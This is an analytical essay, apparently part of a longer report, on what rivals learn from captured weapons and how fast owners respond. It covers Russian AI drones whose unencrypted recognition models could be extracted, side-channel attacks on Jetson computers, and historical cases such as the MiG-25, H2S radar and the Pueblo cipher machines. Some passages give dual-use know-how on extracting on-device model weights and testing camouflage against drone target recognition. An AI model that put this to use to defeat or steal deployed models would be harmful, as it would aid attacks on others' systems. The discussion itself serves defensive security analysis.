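Most of these findings are about hardware. *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (Hubina, 2025) reports a claim by Ukraine's military intelligence service that the V2U can search for and select targets by itself, but the service's evidence is a list of components. Even the list is uncertain, since Hubina's article identifies the circuit board as a Leetop A203 and Tom's Hardware identifies it as an A603. In *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine*, Calibre Defence reasons that a camera and a Jetson together could recognise targets if the drone's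 models were well trained, but cautions that the reality is probably more complicated.

Examiners may publish hardware findings because the findings are useful when made public. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* counts 705 AI-related components in Russian unmanned systems and traces 57 percent of the processors to American companies. In *DIU has detected Nvidia Jetson in Russian "Monochrom" missile*, Ukrainian intelligence uses its discovery to call for tougher sanctions. Publishing a weakness in an enemy's target recognition would prompt the enemy to fix it, which the examiners don't want.

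The most detailed public account of the software concerns a strike on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. Russian forces sent about six Molniya drones towards a petrol station. One hit an apartment building and killed three people. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, Ukrainian experts believe the drones chose their final targets themselves because they had cameras but no antennas for contacting an operator, and none was transmitting.

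Ukrainian officials said the drone's computer was not encrypted. Examiners could see the terrain images the drone used to stay on course, and they said its code showed the kinds of target it had been trained to attack. The Times' reporters photographed the computers in two other wrecked drones, and Nvidia confirmed that those computers were Jetson Orins. The account of the software comes from Ukrainian officials and experts, who had an obvious interest in the case but also had direct access to the drones.

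None of these accounts mentions anyone recovering the trained weights. The examiners probably could have, because a drone without a radio link has to carry its recognition model on board, and Tom's Hardware reports that modules from intact test drones were unencrypted too. A defender can learn what the drone looks for from a list of target types, and with the weights could also test what it fails to recognise.

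Defenders in Zaporizhzhia have propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition. Tom's Hardware doesn't link this tactic to the examination of the drones, and anyone who knew that the drones looked for such tanks might have thought of it. With the weights, the defenders could photograph one covered tank and run the model on the picture to check whether it still recognised the tank before they covered the rest.

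Russia has had similar opportunities. Ukrainian quadcopters killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024, according to Tom's Hardware, and Ukraine has tested drones that select their own targets in occupied Crimea. Any that came down intact could have exposed Ukrainian models in the same way. Each side knows which of its drones did not return, so its detection delay is close to zero, unlike that of a developer whose network someone has secretly entered.

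### What encryption and erasure protect

Phone makers face a milder version of this problem because they ship AI models to people who can take the phone apart. *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on these models, reports that someone with the device can often extract the model from the app or the phone's memory. Encrypting the stored file does not fully prevent this, because the phone must decrypt the weights to use them. Some phones have a protected area in the processor that other software can't read, and developers may run all or part of a model there. According to the survey, existing defences give only partial protection and reduce speed and convenience.

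How well encryption protects a drone's model depends on where the key is kept. If the key is in ordinary storage beside the model, an examiner can read both. If the operators load the key into temporary memory just before launch, it disappears when the power fails, and a wreck with a dead battery contains only an unreadable file. The Molniyas that Ukraine examined had unencrypted storage. Encrypting it would at least have made the terrain images and target list much harder to read.

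Encryption makes erasure quicker, because the drone has to destroy only a short key instead of the whole model. But the drone's computer must still be working and must detect that it is about to be captured. Some of the Russian drones failed to explode on impact, and the same fault might also have stopped an erasure command. Erasure also has to work almost every time, because thousands of drones may carry the same model. If it works 99 times in 100 and the enemy recovers 500 drones, about five will still contain a readable copy.

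An examiner might try to get around the encryption by running a captured computer and measuring its power consumption. Qaiss and colleagues mainly studied this attack, with small Jetson-type computers in mind, and their results are fairly reassuring for the owner. Without noise in the measurements, reconstructing an 11-layer image model took 20,000 measurements. The reconstruction of a 21-layer model was still incomplete after 200,000, and that one attempt used more than $5,000 of computing. With a realistic amount of noise, over 12 million measurements recovered only about a third of another model's first layer and almost none of its second.

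By contrast, fewer than ten measurements revealed the key of an AES cipher under the same noise-free conditions. Commercial chips often protect against this attack, so the difference may be smaller in practice. Still, a designer who encrypts a drone's model should worry more about the key than about the network.

It can be hard to learn what an examiner has obtained, as an incident in 2011 shows. In early December, Iran displayed an American RQ-170, a stealth reconnaissance drone that had been flying from Afghanistan. An Iranian engineer told The Christian Science Monitor that Iran had jammed the drone's communications and fed it false satellite-navigation signals indicating that it was at its base, so that it landed in Iran. American officials said it had malfunctioned.

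In April 2012 Amir Ali Hajizadeh, the commander of the Revolutionary Guards' aerospace force, said that Iranian experts had decoded the drone's data. As proof he gave details of its maintenance in California and said that it had flown over Osama bin Laden's compound in Pakistan. Leon Panetta, the American defence secretary, said he seriously doubted that Iran could have done this. In 2013 Iranian television broadcast video that it said came from the drone. If the video was genuine, Iran could read some of the stored data, but that data might never have been encrypted.

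After Iran obtained the RQ-170, the United States had the same problem as a developer whose weights are in a rival's hands, because it could neither inspect Iran's work on the drone nor trust Iran's account of it. The drone isn't known to have carried a modern trained model. Iran displayed what it called a copy in 2014, and Israeli officials said that an Iranian drone they shot down in 2018 was based on the RQ-170. Iranian engineers could have copied the shape by measuring the airframe, so the resemblance isn't evidence that they read the drone's data.

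## The MiG-25 of 1976: what the examiners learned and what the Soviet Union changed

Outsiders cannot check what Iranian engineers learned from the RQ-170. The examination of a Soviet MiG-25 in 1976 is much better documented, because the United States has declassified many of its specialists' reports. The reports are in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Japan* files, along with diplomatic cables from the same weeks.

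The MiG-25P, which NATO called the Foxbat, was an interceptor built to climb fast and shoot down bombers and reconnaissance aircraft. Before September 1976, American analysts knew its shape mainly from photographs.

### Ten weeks in Japan

On 6 September 1976 Viktor Belenko, a lieutenant in the Soviet air defence forces, left a training flight near Vladivostok and headed for Japan. He flew so low and fast that he disappeared from Japanese radar for 26 minutes, according to *MiG-25 Pilot Defects* (1976), a news digest from the same month. He landed at Hakodate, a civilian airport on the island of Hokkaido, with almost no fuel left and ran off the end of the runway. He fired two warning shots to keep workers away from the aircraft. He asked for asylum in the United States and left for America three days after landing.

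The Soviet Union demanded the aircraft back at once. According to a news report kept by the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, a Japanese official told the Soviet ambassador that Japan was examining the plane for evidence of a suspected airspace violation. Japan let the Americans help dismantle the MiG but not fly it or take it to the United States.

| Date in 1976 | Step |
|---|---|
| 9 September | Japan's justice ministry hands responsibility for the aircraft to the country's Defense Agency |
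| 19 September | A team of 11 Americans starts hands-on work at Hakodate |
| 23 September | The teams finish taking the aircraft apart for transport |
| 24–25 September | An American C-5 transport carries it to Hyakuri air base, near Tokyo |
| 2 October | Japan announces that it will return the aircraft by sea; the examiners plan to run the engines the same day |
| 22 October | The Soviet Union accepts Japan's terms |
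| 11 November | A convoy takes the crates to the port of Hitachi |
| 15 November | The crates leave on a Soviet freighter and reach Vladivostok about three days later |

Accounts differ on the date of the flight to Hyakuri, probably because of the time difference. The Americans planned it for 10 a.m. Washington time on 24 September, which was 11 p.m. in Japan.

The Americans had far less than ten weeks with the aircraft. Japan told them that their direct involvement would have to end when the Japanese and Soviet foreign ministers met in New York in late September. Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state, answered that his experts needed at least several more days. The Americans also asked to measure the aircraft's radar visibility and exhaust heat. The Japanese left both out of their test plan for lack of time, according to a second American report in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential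 Library.

Soviet technicians who inspected the crates complained that about 20 parts were missing. Moscow demanded $10 million from Japan, and Japan billed Moscow $40,000 for transport and damage to the airport, but neither is known to have paid.

### What Western analysts had expected

The first reports of the landing called the MiG-25 the world's fastest, highest-flying, longest-range and most powerful fighter-interceptor, as the columnist Joseph Harsch recalled in The Christian Science Monitor that October. Its large wings had suggested an agile fighter, and concern about it had led the US Air Force to demand more of its own new fighter, the F-15. Kopp (1992) writes in *Foxbat and Foxhound* that until the defection these aircraft "commanded a respect which they hardly deserved" given their real combat capability.

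The public verdict on the aircraft then reversed. Time's *Intelligence bonanza or bust* reported that CIA director George Bush had called the defection an "intelligence bonanza", but that American experts had found the aircraft a "clinker" in many respects.

Specialists at the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which ran the American examination, were less surprised. An internal paper of 24 September said that the analysis so far continued to "generally confirm" earlier American assessments. The DIA had worked out the aircraft's aerodynamics from photographs of a reconnaissance version in East Germany. The agency's speed estimates can be compared with what Belenko said and with later figures from testpilot.ru's *MiG-25PD (product 84D) «FoxBat-E»*, a page on the version the Soviet Union built after the defection.

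| | DIA estimate | Belenko | Later version |
|---|---|---|---|
| High altitude, with missiles | Mach 2.80 | Mach 2.83 | Mach 2.83 |
| High altitude, without missiles | Mach 3.0 | Mach 3.0 | not given |
| Sea level | 540 knots | 640 knots | about 650 knots |

The DIA's earlier estimates of the MiG-25's speed were almost exactly right at high altitude but about 100 knots too low near the ground. The DIA thought the low-altitude error was probably due to the aircraft's extensive use of steel, which would let it withstand more air pressure than the analysts had assumed. The internal paper does not say when the earlier assessments were made, so the DIA may already have revised more alarming ones by then.

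The DIA found that the factory had built Belenko's MiG-25 between December 1975 and March 1976, which made it one of the newest in service, although Time also described it as an early version. The Soviet Union therefore could not dismiss the findings as out of date.

### What came from the aircraft

The examiners tested the airframe with magnets, hardness gauges and chemical analysis. The main structure of the wing and the skins around the fuel tanks were welded steel. They found titanium, which is lighter and withstands heat well, in only a few places, such as the outer leading edges of the wings. The fin, flaps and tail surfaces were aluminium. Testpilot.ru puts the later version at 80 percent steel and 8 percent titanium. HistoryNet says the Soviet Union was short of titanium technology.

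The aircraft was roughly finished, with many buckled skin panels and parts sticking out into the airflow that American designers would have covered. The examiners noted that the designers had worked hard to save weight while largely ignoring drag. They attributed the rough finish to a Soviet practice of using simple methods wherever possible and sophisticated ones only where necessary, rather than to incompetence. Many cockpit switches and fittings came straight from the older MiG-21.

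The engines were large turbojets with afterburners, which burn extra fuel in the exhaust for more thrust. The DIA found that their parts were made of the same materials as the corresponding parts of the MiG-21's engine. The Americans wanted to ship one engine to the United States for further study. Japan responded favourably, but the American ambassador had serious reservations.

The most important weakness was in the radar. A low-flying aircraft is hard to pick out from above because the ground also reflects radar. A radar can separate the two by measuring the Doppler effect, the change in frequency that movement causes. The examiners found no sign that Belenko's radar did this or had any other "look-down" capability. The aircraft could therefore intercept high-flying bombers but would struggle to find the low-flying ones that Western air forces had since adopted.

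The radar also used vacuum tubes at a time when Western designers had largely moved to transistors. The choice may have been deliberate, because tubes withstand the effects of a nuclear explosion better than early transistors did. Newspapers treated the tubes as proof of backwardness, but Japanese experts told the Associated Press that they had not yet settled whether they were. The radar antenna had 15 separate inputs, and after three days of work the examiners could not tell what all of them were for.

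### What came from the manual and from Belenko

Belenko brought the pilot's manual to help American experts evaluate the aircraft, according to The Aviationist's *The Story Of The Soviet Pilot Who Defected To Japan* (2016). How much the manual helped is hard to tell, because the DIA's first report does not credit any particular finding to it.

Belenko's contribution is easier to trace. Censors removed the source's name from the debriefing reports in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, but the reports' subject matter and dates make it very likely that he was the source. He explained how pilots used the aircraft, which the examiners could not have learned from its parts.

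He said the MiG-25's designers had meant it to stop the XB-70, an American bomber that never entered service. The MiG's main target was now the SR-71, an American reconnaissance aircraft that flew at about three times the speed of sound. The MiG could catch an SR-71 only by approaching head-on from 7,000 metres below, with ground controllers directing the interception. The main fuze in its missiles could not detect a target moving faster than 3,250 kilometres an hour, roughly Mach 3.1 at that height. Above that speed, the missile depended on a backup optical fuze.

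The reports also gave the engine's thrust as 11,200 kilograms, the same figure testpilot.ru gives, and said each engine went back to the factory for overhaul after 250 hours. They described an automatic system that let ground controllers steer the aircraft. Soviet engineers hoped it would eventually fire the missiles too, but in 1976 pilots could use it only in training.

Range is less well documented. The DIA's first report gives no figure. Testpilot.ru lists the later version's range as 1,730 kilometres at subsonic speed and 1,250 kilometres at Mach 2.35. These figures give little support to the early talk of record range.

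Some of the most useful information was about the regiments rather than the aircraft. One regiment had begun switching from the much older MiG-17 to the MiG-25 in August 1975. It still lacked some of its 36 aircraft and had only five instructors. Regiments changing aircraft could need up to two years to become fully ready for combat. American analysts had other sources that agreed with some of this information, including the expansion of pilot training.

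### The Soviet response

According to testpilot.ru, the Soviet Council of Ministers ordered an urgent upgrade of the aircraft's weapons on the fourth day after the defection. That was more than a week before the American team started work, so the Soviet leadership did not wait for the examiners' findings. Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, dates the decree to November 1976. A quick order in September and a formal decree in November would explain the difference, but neither account mentions both.

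The two accounts agree better on what followed. The result was the MiG-25PD, which NATO called the Foxbat-E.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| By the end of August 1977 | Engineers fit three aircraft with the new armament |
| 19 November 1977 | The first of the new aircraft flies |
| 1978 | The factory at Gorky starts series production, and a repair plant converts the first two older aircraft |
| February 1979 | The second phase of official trials of the new version ends |
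| June 1979 | Official trials of the converted aircraft end |
| 1980 | The air defence forces formally accept the new version |
| 1983 | The last conversion is complete |
| 1984 | Production ends after more than 150 new aircraft |

These dates are uncertain. Testpilot.ru's own table of specifications gives 1979 as the year of acceptance. Other references date the end of production to 1982 and the end of the conversions to 1984, and put the number of converted aircraft at about 370.

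The main change was a new radar, the Sapfir-25. *Sapfir Radar*, a technical history, says that its developers gave it very high priority because the defection had compromised the old one. To save time, they adapted the radar of the MiG-23ML fighter, which could already detect aircraft flying below it. They added a larger antenna, which helped it detect a bomber at 100 to 115 kilometres. For an approaching target below the radar, the range fell by 30 percent, to about 70 to 80 kilometres. The new radar also used a different frequency and resisted jamming better, so what the examiners had learned about the old one became less useful.

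The new radar needed a longer nose and more electrical power, which required new generators and gearboxes on the engines. The engineers also changed the missiles' homing heads and added short-range missiles. A new infrared sensor let the pilot find a target by its heat, without switching on the radar and revealing his presence. Even with a suitable radar available, the modified aircraft first flew more than 14 months after the defection.

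### The identification system

Military aircraft carry equipment that answers a coded radio challenge so that their own side doesn't shoot them down. The Americans planned to examine this equipment, and Japanese officials listed it among their main interests. Neither testpilot.ru nor Weapons and Warfare mentions the Soviet Union replacing its whole identification system after the defection, though popular accounts often say it had to, at great expense. Neither gives a cost for any part of the Soviet response.

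According to the debriefing reports, an officer gave the pilots their identification codes and callsigns on the morning of a flight. Changing the codes was therefore routine, and the ones Belenko knew would soon have been worthless. But if the examiners had worked out how the equipment processed codes, Soviet engineers would have had to modify it in every aircraft and ground station that used it, and keep the units that exchanged codes compatible during the changeover. The Soviet Union quite possibly did this, but without a dated document the modification does not belong in the timetable.

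### What could change, and how quickly

| Time needed | Exposed feature | Soviet response |
|---|---|---|
| Days or weeks | Identification codes and callsigns | Issue new ones, as units already did |
| 14 months to a first flight, about seven years for the whole fleet | Radar frequency, weakness against jamming, and inability to look down | Fit the Sapfir-25 to new and existing aircraft |
| The same programme | Missile guidance and lack of short-range missiles | Fit new homing heads and add short-range missiles |
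| The same programme | Short range | Add an external fuel tank, which raised subsonic range to 2,400 kilometres |
| A new aircraft | Steel structure, weight, drag and poor manoeuvrability | Replace the MiG-25 with the MiG-31 |

The times in the first row are estimates. The others come from the dates above and show how slowly a repair reaches a large fleet. In 1980, when the new version was officially ready, pilots were still flying older aircraft with the radar the Americans had examined. An opponent might have met one of these aircraft at any time until the last was converted.

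The Soviet Union could not repair the aircraft's reputation. HistoryNet argues that uncertainty about the MiG-25's capabilities had kept the SR-71 out of Soviet airspace for several years. Belenko removed most of the uncertainty that had helped deter those flights when he explained how narrow the conditions for an interception were.

### What the defection caused

The MiG-31 first flew in September 1975, a year before Belenko defected, so it was not a response to him. He told the Americans about it. Soviet designers also knew before 1976 that the MiG-25's radar could not detect aircraft flying below it against the ground, since the MiG-23ML's radar could. They would probably have given their air defences this ability eventually without the defection.

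The defection seems to have determined how soon the Soviet Union upgraded the MiG-25 and how many aircraft it converted. Both testpilot.ru and *Sapfir Radar* present the upgrade as a direct result of the defection. The new radar frequency and better resistance to jamming fit that explanation, because both are especially valuable when an enemy has studied the old radar. The decision to convert the existing fleet when a successor was already flying fits it too. Some other changes, such as the longer-lasting engines and the extra fuel tank, did not make up for any lost secret and look more like ordinary improvements that engineers added while the aircraft were in the workshop.

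The Soviet Union sold some of the new aircraft to Iraq, Syria and Algeria, but fitted the export versions with the old type of radar. Selling that radar revealed less now that the Americans had already taken one apart.

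## Captured mines, radars, missiles and cipher machines

The Soviet Union needed years to repair its MiG-25 fleet. Some owners of other captured systems responded within a day, while others had nothing they could usefully change. Much depended on which part of the system the rival had seen and whether the owner had designed that part to be replaced.

### A magnetic mine on the Thames mudflats

In the autumn of 1939, German mines were sinking ships in British channels that minesweepers had already cleared. Most mines at the time floated at the end of a cable and exploded when a hull struck them. A minesweeper could cut the cable by dragging a wire through the water. The new mines lay on the seabed and exploded under ships that never touched them. Mines sank 27 merchant ships in November, and the navy feared it would have to close the port of London.

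The Admiralty suspected a magnetic trigger, partly because Britain had laid magnetic mines in 1918, but it did not know what change in the magnetic field set the German ones off. On the evening of 22 November, watchers at Shoeburyness, on the Thames estuary, saw an aircraft drop an object by parachute, and low tide left it on the mud. The next day Lieutenant Commander John Ouvry and a small naval team removed its detonators with non-magnetic tools. Specialists at the navy's mine establishment in Portsmouth took the mine apart and understood the trigger by about 24 November.

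A steel ship concentrates the Earth's magnetic field in its hull, so the field directly beneath it is slightly stronger than in open water. The mine contained a balanced magnetic needle. When a ship passed over, the stronger field tipped the needle, which closed an electrical circuit and fired the charge.

Electricians could cancel most of this effect by running a cable around the hull and passing a current through it in the direction that made the cable's magnetic field oppose the ship's. Suppose the needle tips when the field changes by 50 units, and the ship changes it by 60. A cable that produces 45 units the other way leaves a change of 15, too little to fire the mine. The navy called this degaussing, after the gauss, a unit of magnetism.

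The cancelling did not have to be exact. At some distance from the hull, a ship's field weakens roughly with the cube of the distance. If a ship would have set off a mine 25 metres away, cancelling 80 percent of its field let it pass within about 15 metres without setting it off.

Permanent coils were expensive, so many smaller ships got a cheaper treatment called wiping. A crew drew a cable carrying a heavy current up the ship's side, which left a weak opposing magnetism in the steel. Crews had to renew the effect as it wore off, but the method was quick. For the Dunkirk evacuation of 1940, naval teams wiped 400 ships in four days. By then the navy could also clear the mines. Two sweepers steamed side by side, trailing long electric cables, and sent pulses of current through the seawater to imitate the field of a passing ship.

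The main German reply was a mine that was triggered by a ship's noise. It appeared in British waters in the late summer of 1940, about nine months after the recovery at Shoeburyness. German engineers had already been working on other triggers, so the capture may have done little to speed them up. The Germans also began to booby-trap their mines, and one killed several of the men dismantling it.

Germany could change its mines much faster than the Soviet Union could change its MiG-25s, because a mine works only once and every new batch could have a different trigger, though nobody could alter the mines already on the seabed.

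### The radar that crashed near Rotterdam

H2S was a British radar that drew a rough map of the ground beneath a bomber, so the crew could find a city through cloud or darkness. It depended on the cavity magnetron, a copper block with holes in it that produced powerful radio waves only about 9 centimetres long.

Shorter waves let an antenna of a given width produce a narrower radar beam, because the beam's angle in radians is roughly the wavelength divided by the antenna's width. At a wavelength of 9 centimetres, an antenna 90 centimetres wide gives a beam of about 6 degrees. Many earlier British radars used waves of 1.5 metres and would have needed an antenna 15 metres wide to produce an equally narrow beam.

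British officials had hesitated to send the magnetron over Germany because its solid copper block was likely to survive a crash and even a demolition charge. Bombers first used H2S radar in a raid on 30 January 1943. Three nights later, a Stirling bomber carrying a set crashed near Rotterdam. German officials told the electronics company Telefunken to examine the wreckage and build six replicas.

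The capture revealed which wavelength to listen for. A fairly simple receiver tuned to that wavelength can detect a radar from farther away than the radar can detect the aircraft or ship carrying the receiver. This is because the radar's signal has to reach the target and return, so the strength of the echo falls with the fourth power of the distance, while the receiver needs only the outward signal, which falls with the square.

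The German receiver, Naxos, entered service in September 1943, seven months after the crash. Night fighters used one version to home in on bombers that had H2S switched on. Another version warned surfaced submarines of British patrol aircraft, which searched for them with a slightly modified H2S.

The submarines went a long time without that warning because their existing receiver, Metox, was designed for 1.5-metre waves and could not detect the new radar. In August 1943 the German navy suspected that British aircraft were homing in on faint signals from Metox, and ordered crews to switch it off. Germany had captured the H2S six months earlier, but Telefunken's findings were of little use to the crews until someone had connected them to the attacks and built enough receivers.

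Germany also used the magnetron in its own radars, but very slowly. Telefunken made only a handful of the ground-mapping version. A version for night fighters reached the air force in April 1945, 26 months after the crash, and only about 25 were used.

In November 1943, about two months after Naxos appeared, a few British bombers began using a 3-centimetre H2S that Naxos could not detect. British engineers had wanted the shorter wavelength for a sharper picture, so the change was only partly a response to the capture. Most of the force kept the older set well into 1944, and the crews' best protection was to use it as little as possible.

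The British kept using another radar, Monica, because they didn't know the Germans had found a weakness in it. Monica warned bomber crews of fighters behind them. The Germans recovered a set in February 1943, a week after it entered service, and by early 1944 their night fighters had a receiver called Flensburg that could follow its signals. The British learned of this only in July 1944, when a German crew landed a fighter with Flensburg at a British airfield by mistake. After British scientists examined the receiver, Bomber Command took Monica out of its aircraft, a simple fix that came 17 months after the capture.

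### The bomber that Tupolev copied

The Soviet Union was neutral in the war between the United States and Japan until August 1945. When damaged American B-29 bombers made emergency landings in the Soviet Far East, it interned the crews and kept the aircraft. The first arrived on 29 July 1944, and two more landed intact that November. The B-29 had pressurised cabins and remote-controlled gun turrets. The Soviet Union had no comparable bomber, and in mid-1945 Stalin ordered the designer Andrei Tupolev to copy the B-29.

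Tupolev's engineers took one aircraft apart, flew another and kept the third for reference. The materials caused trouble from the start because American sheet metal came in fractions of an inch and Soviet mills worked in millimetres. For a part made from one-sixteenth-inch sheet, which is 1.59 millimetres thick, a 1.5-millimetre sheet would have been more than 5 percent thinner and a 2-millimetre sheet 26 percent heavier. The engineers had to choose a thickness for each part and check its strength.

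The new aircraft, the Tu-4, used engines from a line of Soviet designs that had begun before the war, rather than copied ones. Even with its own engines and three complete examples to study, the Soviet Union took 34 months from the first landing to fly its copy, on 19 May 1947. The Tu-4 entered service in 1949, and Soviet factories built 847.

The United States knew at once that it had lost the bombers, but not what the Soviet Union was doing with them. In August 1947, Western observers at a Moscow air show saw three bombers that could have been the interned ones. A fourth aircraft, an airliner with B-29 wings, then showed that the Soviet Union was building its own B-29s.

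The Soviet copy of the B-29 could reach American cities on a one-way flight, and in August 1949 the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb. The United States could not remove this threat by changing its own B-29s, so it built up radar stations and interceptors through the 1950s.

The Tu-4 also gave Soviet fighter pilots a copy of the B-29 to practise against. In October 1951, Soviet-built MiG-15s over Korea inflicted such heavy losses on B-29s that the US Air Force moved them to night raids. Those losses aren't evidence that studying the captured aircraft had helped, because a propeller-driven bomber from the Second World War was an easy target for a jet fighter.

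### The Sidewinder and the K-13

The Sidewinder was an American missile that homed in on the heat of a jet engine. On 24 September 1958, Taiwanese pilots fired several at Chinese fighters over the Taiwan Strait, the first use of a guided air-to-air missile in combat. In the best-known account, one missile stuck in a Chinese MiG-17 without exploding and the pilot flew it home. In other accounts, the Chinese recovered a missile from the ground. China passed one to the Soviet Union, though the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev later complained that the Chinese had stalled for months before handing it over.

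A mirror in the Sidewinder's nose focused infrared light on a small detector behind a spinning patterned disc. The disc chopped the light from a hot exhaust into flashes whose timing indicated the target's direction. The missile steered by a rule that sailors know from collisions, which is that two ships will meet if each stays on the same bearing from the other as they get closer. Pointing straight at the target would have left the missile chasing it from behind.

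The missile therefore turned in proportion to how fast the target's bearing was changing. With a multiplier of four, a bearing that drifted by 2 degrees a second would make the missile turn at 8 degrees a second until the drift stopped.

The Sidewinder missile had remarkably few parts. To stop it from rolling, for example, its designers put a small notched wheel on each tail fin. The airflow spun the wheels, which then resisted the roll as gyroscopes do. Once Soviet engineers had seen such a device in the captured missile, they could copy it and use the same ideas in later missiles. Gennady Sokolovsky, later chief engineer of the bureau that designed many of them, compared the Sidewinder to a university course in missile construction.

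The Soviet copy, the K-13, entered service in 1960, about two years after the battle, and had the original's limitations. Its detector could pick up only the hottest parts of an engine, so a pilot had to fire from behind the target, and the sun or a hard turn could make the missile miss. American crews who faced the K-13 over Vietnam could draw on everything their own services knew about those faults.

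The United States could not take the Sidewinder design back, but it could improve its own missiles. A version with a cooled, more sensitive detector arrived in the mid-1960s, and one that could attack from any direction followed in the late 1970s. The American services wanted both improvements anyway, so neither date really shows how long it took to repair the loss. In 1967 Soviet agents stole another Sidewinder from a West German air base and sent it to Moscow by air freight, apparently because the Soviets thought they could still learn from it.

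### Why Washington could tolerate losing the Pueblo's machines

On 23 January 1968, North Korean forces seized USS Pueblo, an American ship that was intercepting radio and radar signals off their coast. It carried ten cipher machines of four types. The National Security Agency's *Cryptographic Damage Assessment* (1969) concluded that North Korea had obtained most of the cipher material on board, but the agency called the threat from the loss of the machines "minimal".

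The agency was relying on Kerckhoffs's principle, since the machines could not decrypt messages without the right keys. In a toy cipher, for example, the machine moves each letter forward through the alphabet by the number of places given in the key. With the key 3, 1, 4, 2, the word SHIP becomes VIMR. A captor who has the machine and intercepts VIMR still can't tell what it means, because the key 2, 8, 25, 7 would turn TANK into VIMR too.

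Real machines generate a long, complicated series of changes from a short key, but the principle is the same. Boak (1973), in *A History of U.S. Communications Security*, told the agency's trainees that keys "absolutely determine the specific encryption process". He said the aim was to make messages take more resources to break than they were worth to the other side.

American designers had planned for the capture of cipher machines. According to NSA's *Possible Damage Resulting from Compromise of Technical or Personnel of the Pueblo*, written while North Korea still held the crew, every machine the agency had produced in 20 years used a changeable key. Operators set a new key at least every 24 hours, from a printed list or a punched card that in effect rewired the machine. The paper argued that even capturing the machines and key lists together would do no lasting harm, because the agency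 had immediately begun to replace the keys. At worst, the captors could read a few messages to and from the Pueblo.

The crew had 30 to 45 minutes to destroy the machines. They had never practised this, and worked in a cramped room with hammers and an axe. They knocked components off circuit boards, left the pieces on the deck, and had no time to destroy the spare parts. The NSA thought it highly probable that the North Koreans could assemble at least one working machine of each of three of the four types.

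North Korean electronics experts also questioned the technicians who maintained the machines. One technician drew simplified diagrams with deliberate gaps and errors, but his interrogators later confronted him with pages from the captured manual. NSA estimated that the interrogations saved the North Koreans three to six months of technical analysis, but did not estimate how long the whole analysis took.

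Replacing the keys was much faster than any of this. On 24 January, the day after the capture, Washington ordered everyone who shared the main systems' keys to stop using them. Replacing the simpler codes for tactical messages took longer, but the navy had finished by 1 March.

New keys protected only new messages. The Pueblo also still carried keys from November and December 1967, although navy rules required the ship to destroy each month's keys by the 15th of the following month. Headquarters had mailed the ship a list of material to destroy, but the post office returned it undelivered. Officials assumed the crew had followed the rules anyway, and learned otherwise only when they debriefed the crew in December 1968 and January 1969. Until then, nobody had reviewed the two months of exposed messages. NSA doubted that North Korea had recorded the traffic, but the Soviet Union might have,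 and could have matched its recordings to the captured keys.

The keys did not protect documents that the crew had stored in plain language. NSA's *Cryptologic/Cryptographic Damage Assessment* estimated that North Korea had obtained 50 to 80 percent of the classified documents on board. They included material on which foreign signals the United States could intercept and how well it understood them. The agency feared that other governments would use this information to change their communications, which could harm American intelligence for ten years.

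According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the inquiries, a joint intelligence team analysed 7,000 to 8,000 messages that the ship had received and called their loss a major compromise of intelligence sources and methods in Southeast Asia.

### How John Walker sold the keys

The assumption that the keys were safe was already false when North Korea captured the Pueblo. John Walker, a navy radio specialist, had approached the Soviet embassy in Washington in October 1967, according to USNI News' *The Navy's Biggest Betrayal* (2014). Station HYPO, a blog on the history of naval codebreaking, reports that he left a package of KW-7 keys at a hiding place in the Virginia countryside in early January 1968. The Pueblo had two KW-7s aboard when it was captured later that month.

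To read a message, the Soviet Union needed a recording of the signal, an understanding of the machine and the key for that day. It already recorded American signals on a huge scale. The Pueblo could supply the machine, and Walker supplied the keys. In its 1969 assessment, NSA judged it unlikely but possible that the communists also had the keys, which Walker had by then been selling for more than a year.

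After the capture, NSA kept a modified KW-7 in service and relied on daily key changes to protect it, according to Station HYPO. Neither measure protected it from Walker's buyers, because he could copy new keys as they reached him and also sold the manual that described the modifications. Similarly, a developer that replaces a stolen model while the thief still has access may have the replacement stolen too.

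According to Crypto Museum, which documents historical cipher equipment, the Soviet Union decrypted more than a million messages by combining Walker's keys with knowledge from the Pueblo. The museum infers that North Korea gave the Soviets a captured KW-7. They might have managed without it, since Walker also sold them technical manuals. Walker later claimed as an excuse that the Pueblo's capture had already compromised the first material he sold, but he had sold it before the capture.

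Walker also compromised the fleet broadcast, which carried all the navy's operational orders to ships at sea. In a thesis on the system, Major Laura Heath of the US Army asked why it was "so completely defenseless against one rogue sailor" (quoted in Schneier, 2009, *John Walker and the Fleet Broadcasting System*). *Masters thesis analysis of spy case* (2005) gives part of her answer, which is that far too many people had access to the keys and the navy's audits could not have detected illicit copying even in theory. An auditor who counts key lists will find the right number even if someone has photographed them.

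According to the CIA's *Ultra and the Walker Case*, the Soviets could read the US Navy's secure communications from 1967 to 1984. The FBI learned of the breach from Walker's former wife, not from the navy noticing that its secrets were leaking, and arrested Walker in 1985.

Owners of ciphers are often slow to accept that a rival is reading their messages. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Ultra and Walkers* compares the American failure to recognize this with that of Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commanded Germany's submarines. The British took a complete naval Enigma cipher machine from the submarine U-110 in May 1941, yet his experts assured him throughout the war that his messages were secure. The article argues that 20 years of American military "failures" should likewise have raised suspicion. That is easier to say in hindsight, because most failed operations have other plausible explanations.

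### The times compared

The times below run from the capture, or in Walker's case from his first approach to the Soviet embassy.

| Case | Start | What the rival achieved, and when | How the owner replied, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| German magnetic mine | November 1939 | Understood the trigger in about 2 days; had ways to protect ships and clear mines within months | Noise-triggered mines after about 9 months |
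| British H2S radar | February 1943 | Naxos receiver after 7 months; night-fighter radar after 26 months | 3-centimetre radar on a few bombers after 9 months |
| American B-29 | July 1944 | First flight of the Tu-4 after 34 months | No repair possible; stronger air defences over several years |
| Sidewinder | September 1958 | K-13 in service after about 2 years | Better Sidewinder after about 7 years |
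| Pueblo's cipher machines | January 1968 | Total time unknown; interrogation saved 3 to 6 months | Main keys withdrawn after 1 day; tactical codes replaced within 6 weeks |
| Walker's keys | October 1967 | Could read messages once it had the machine's design and recorded signals | Arrest after more than 17 years |
| Soviet MiG-25 | September 1976 | First findings within weeks | Upgraded aircraft flew after 14 months; whole fleet took about 7 years |

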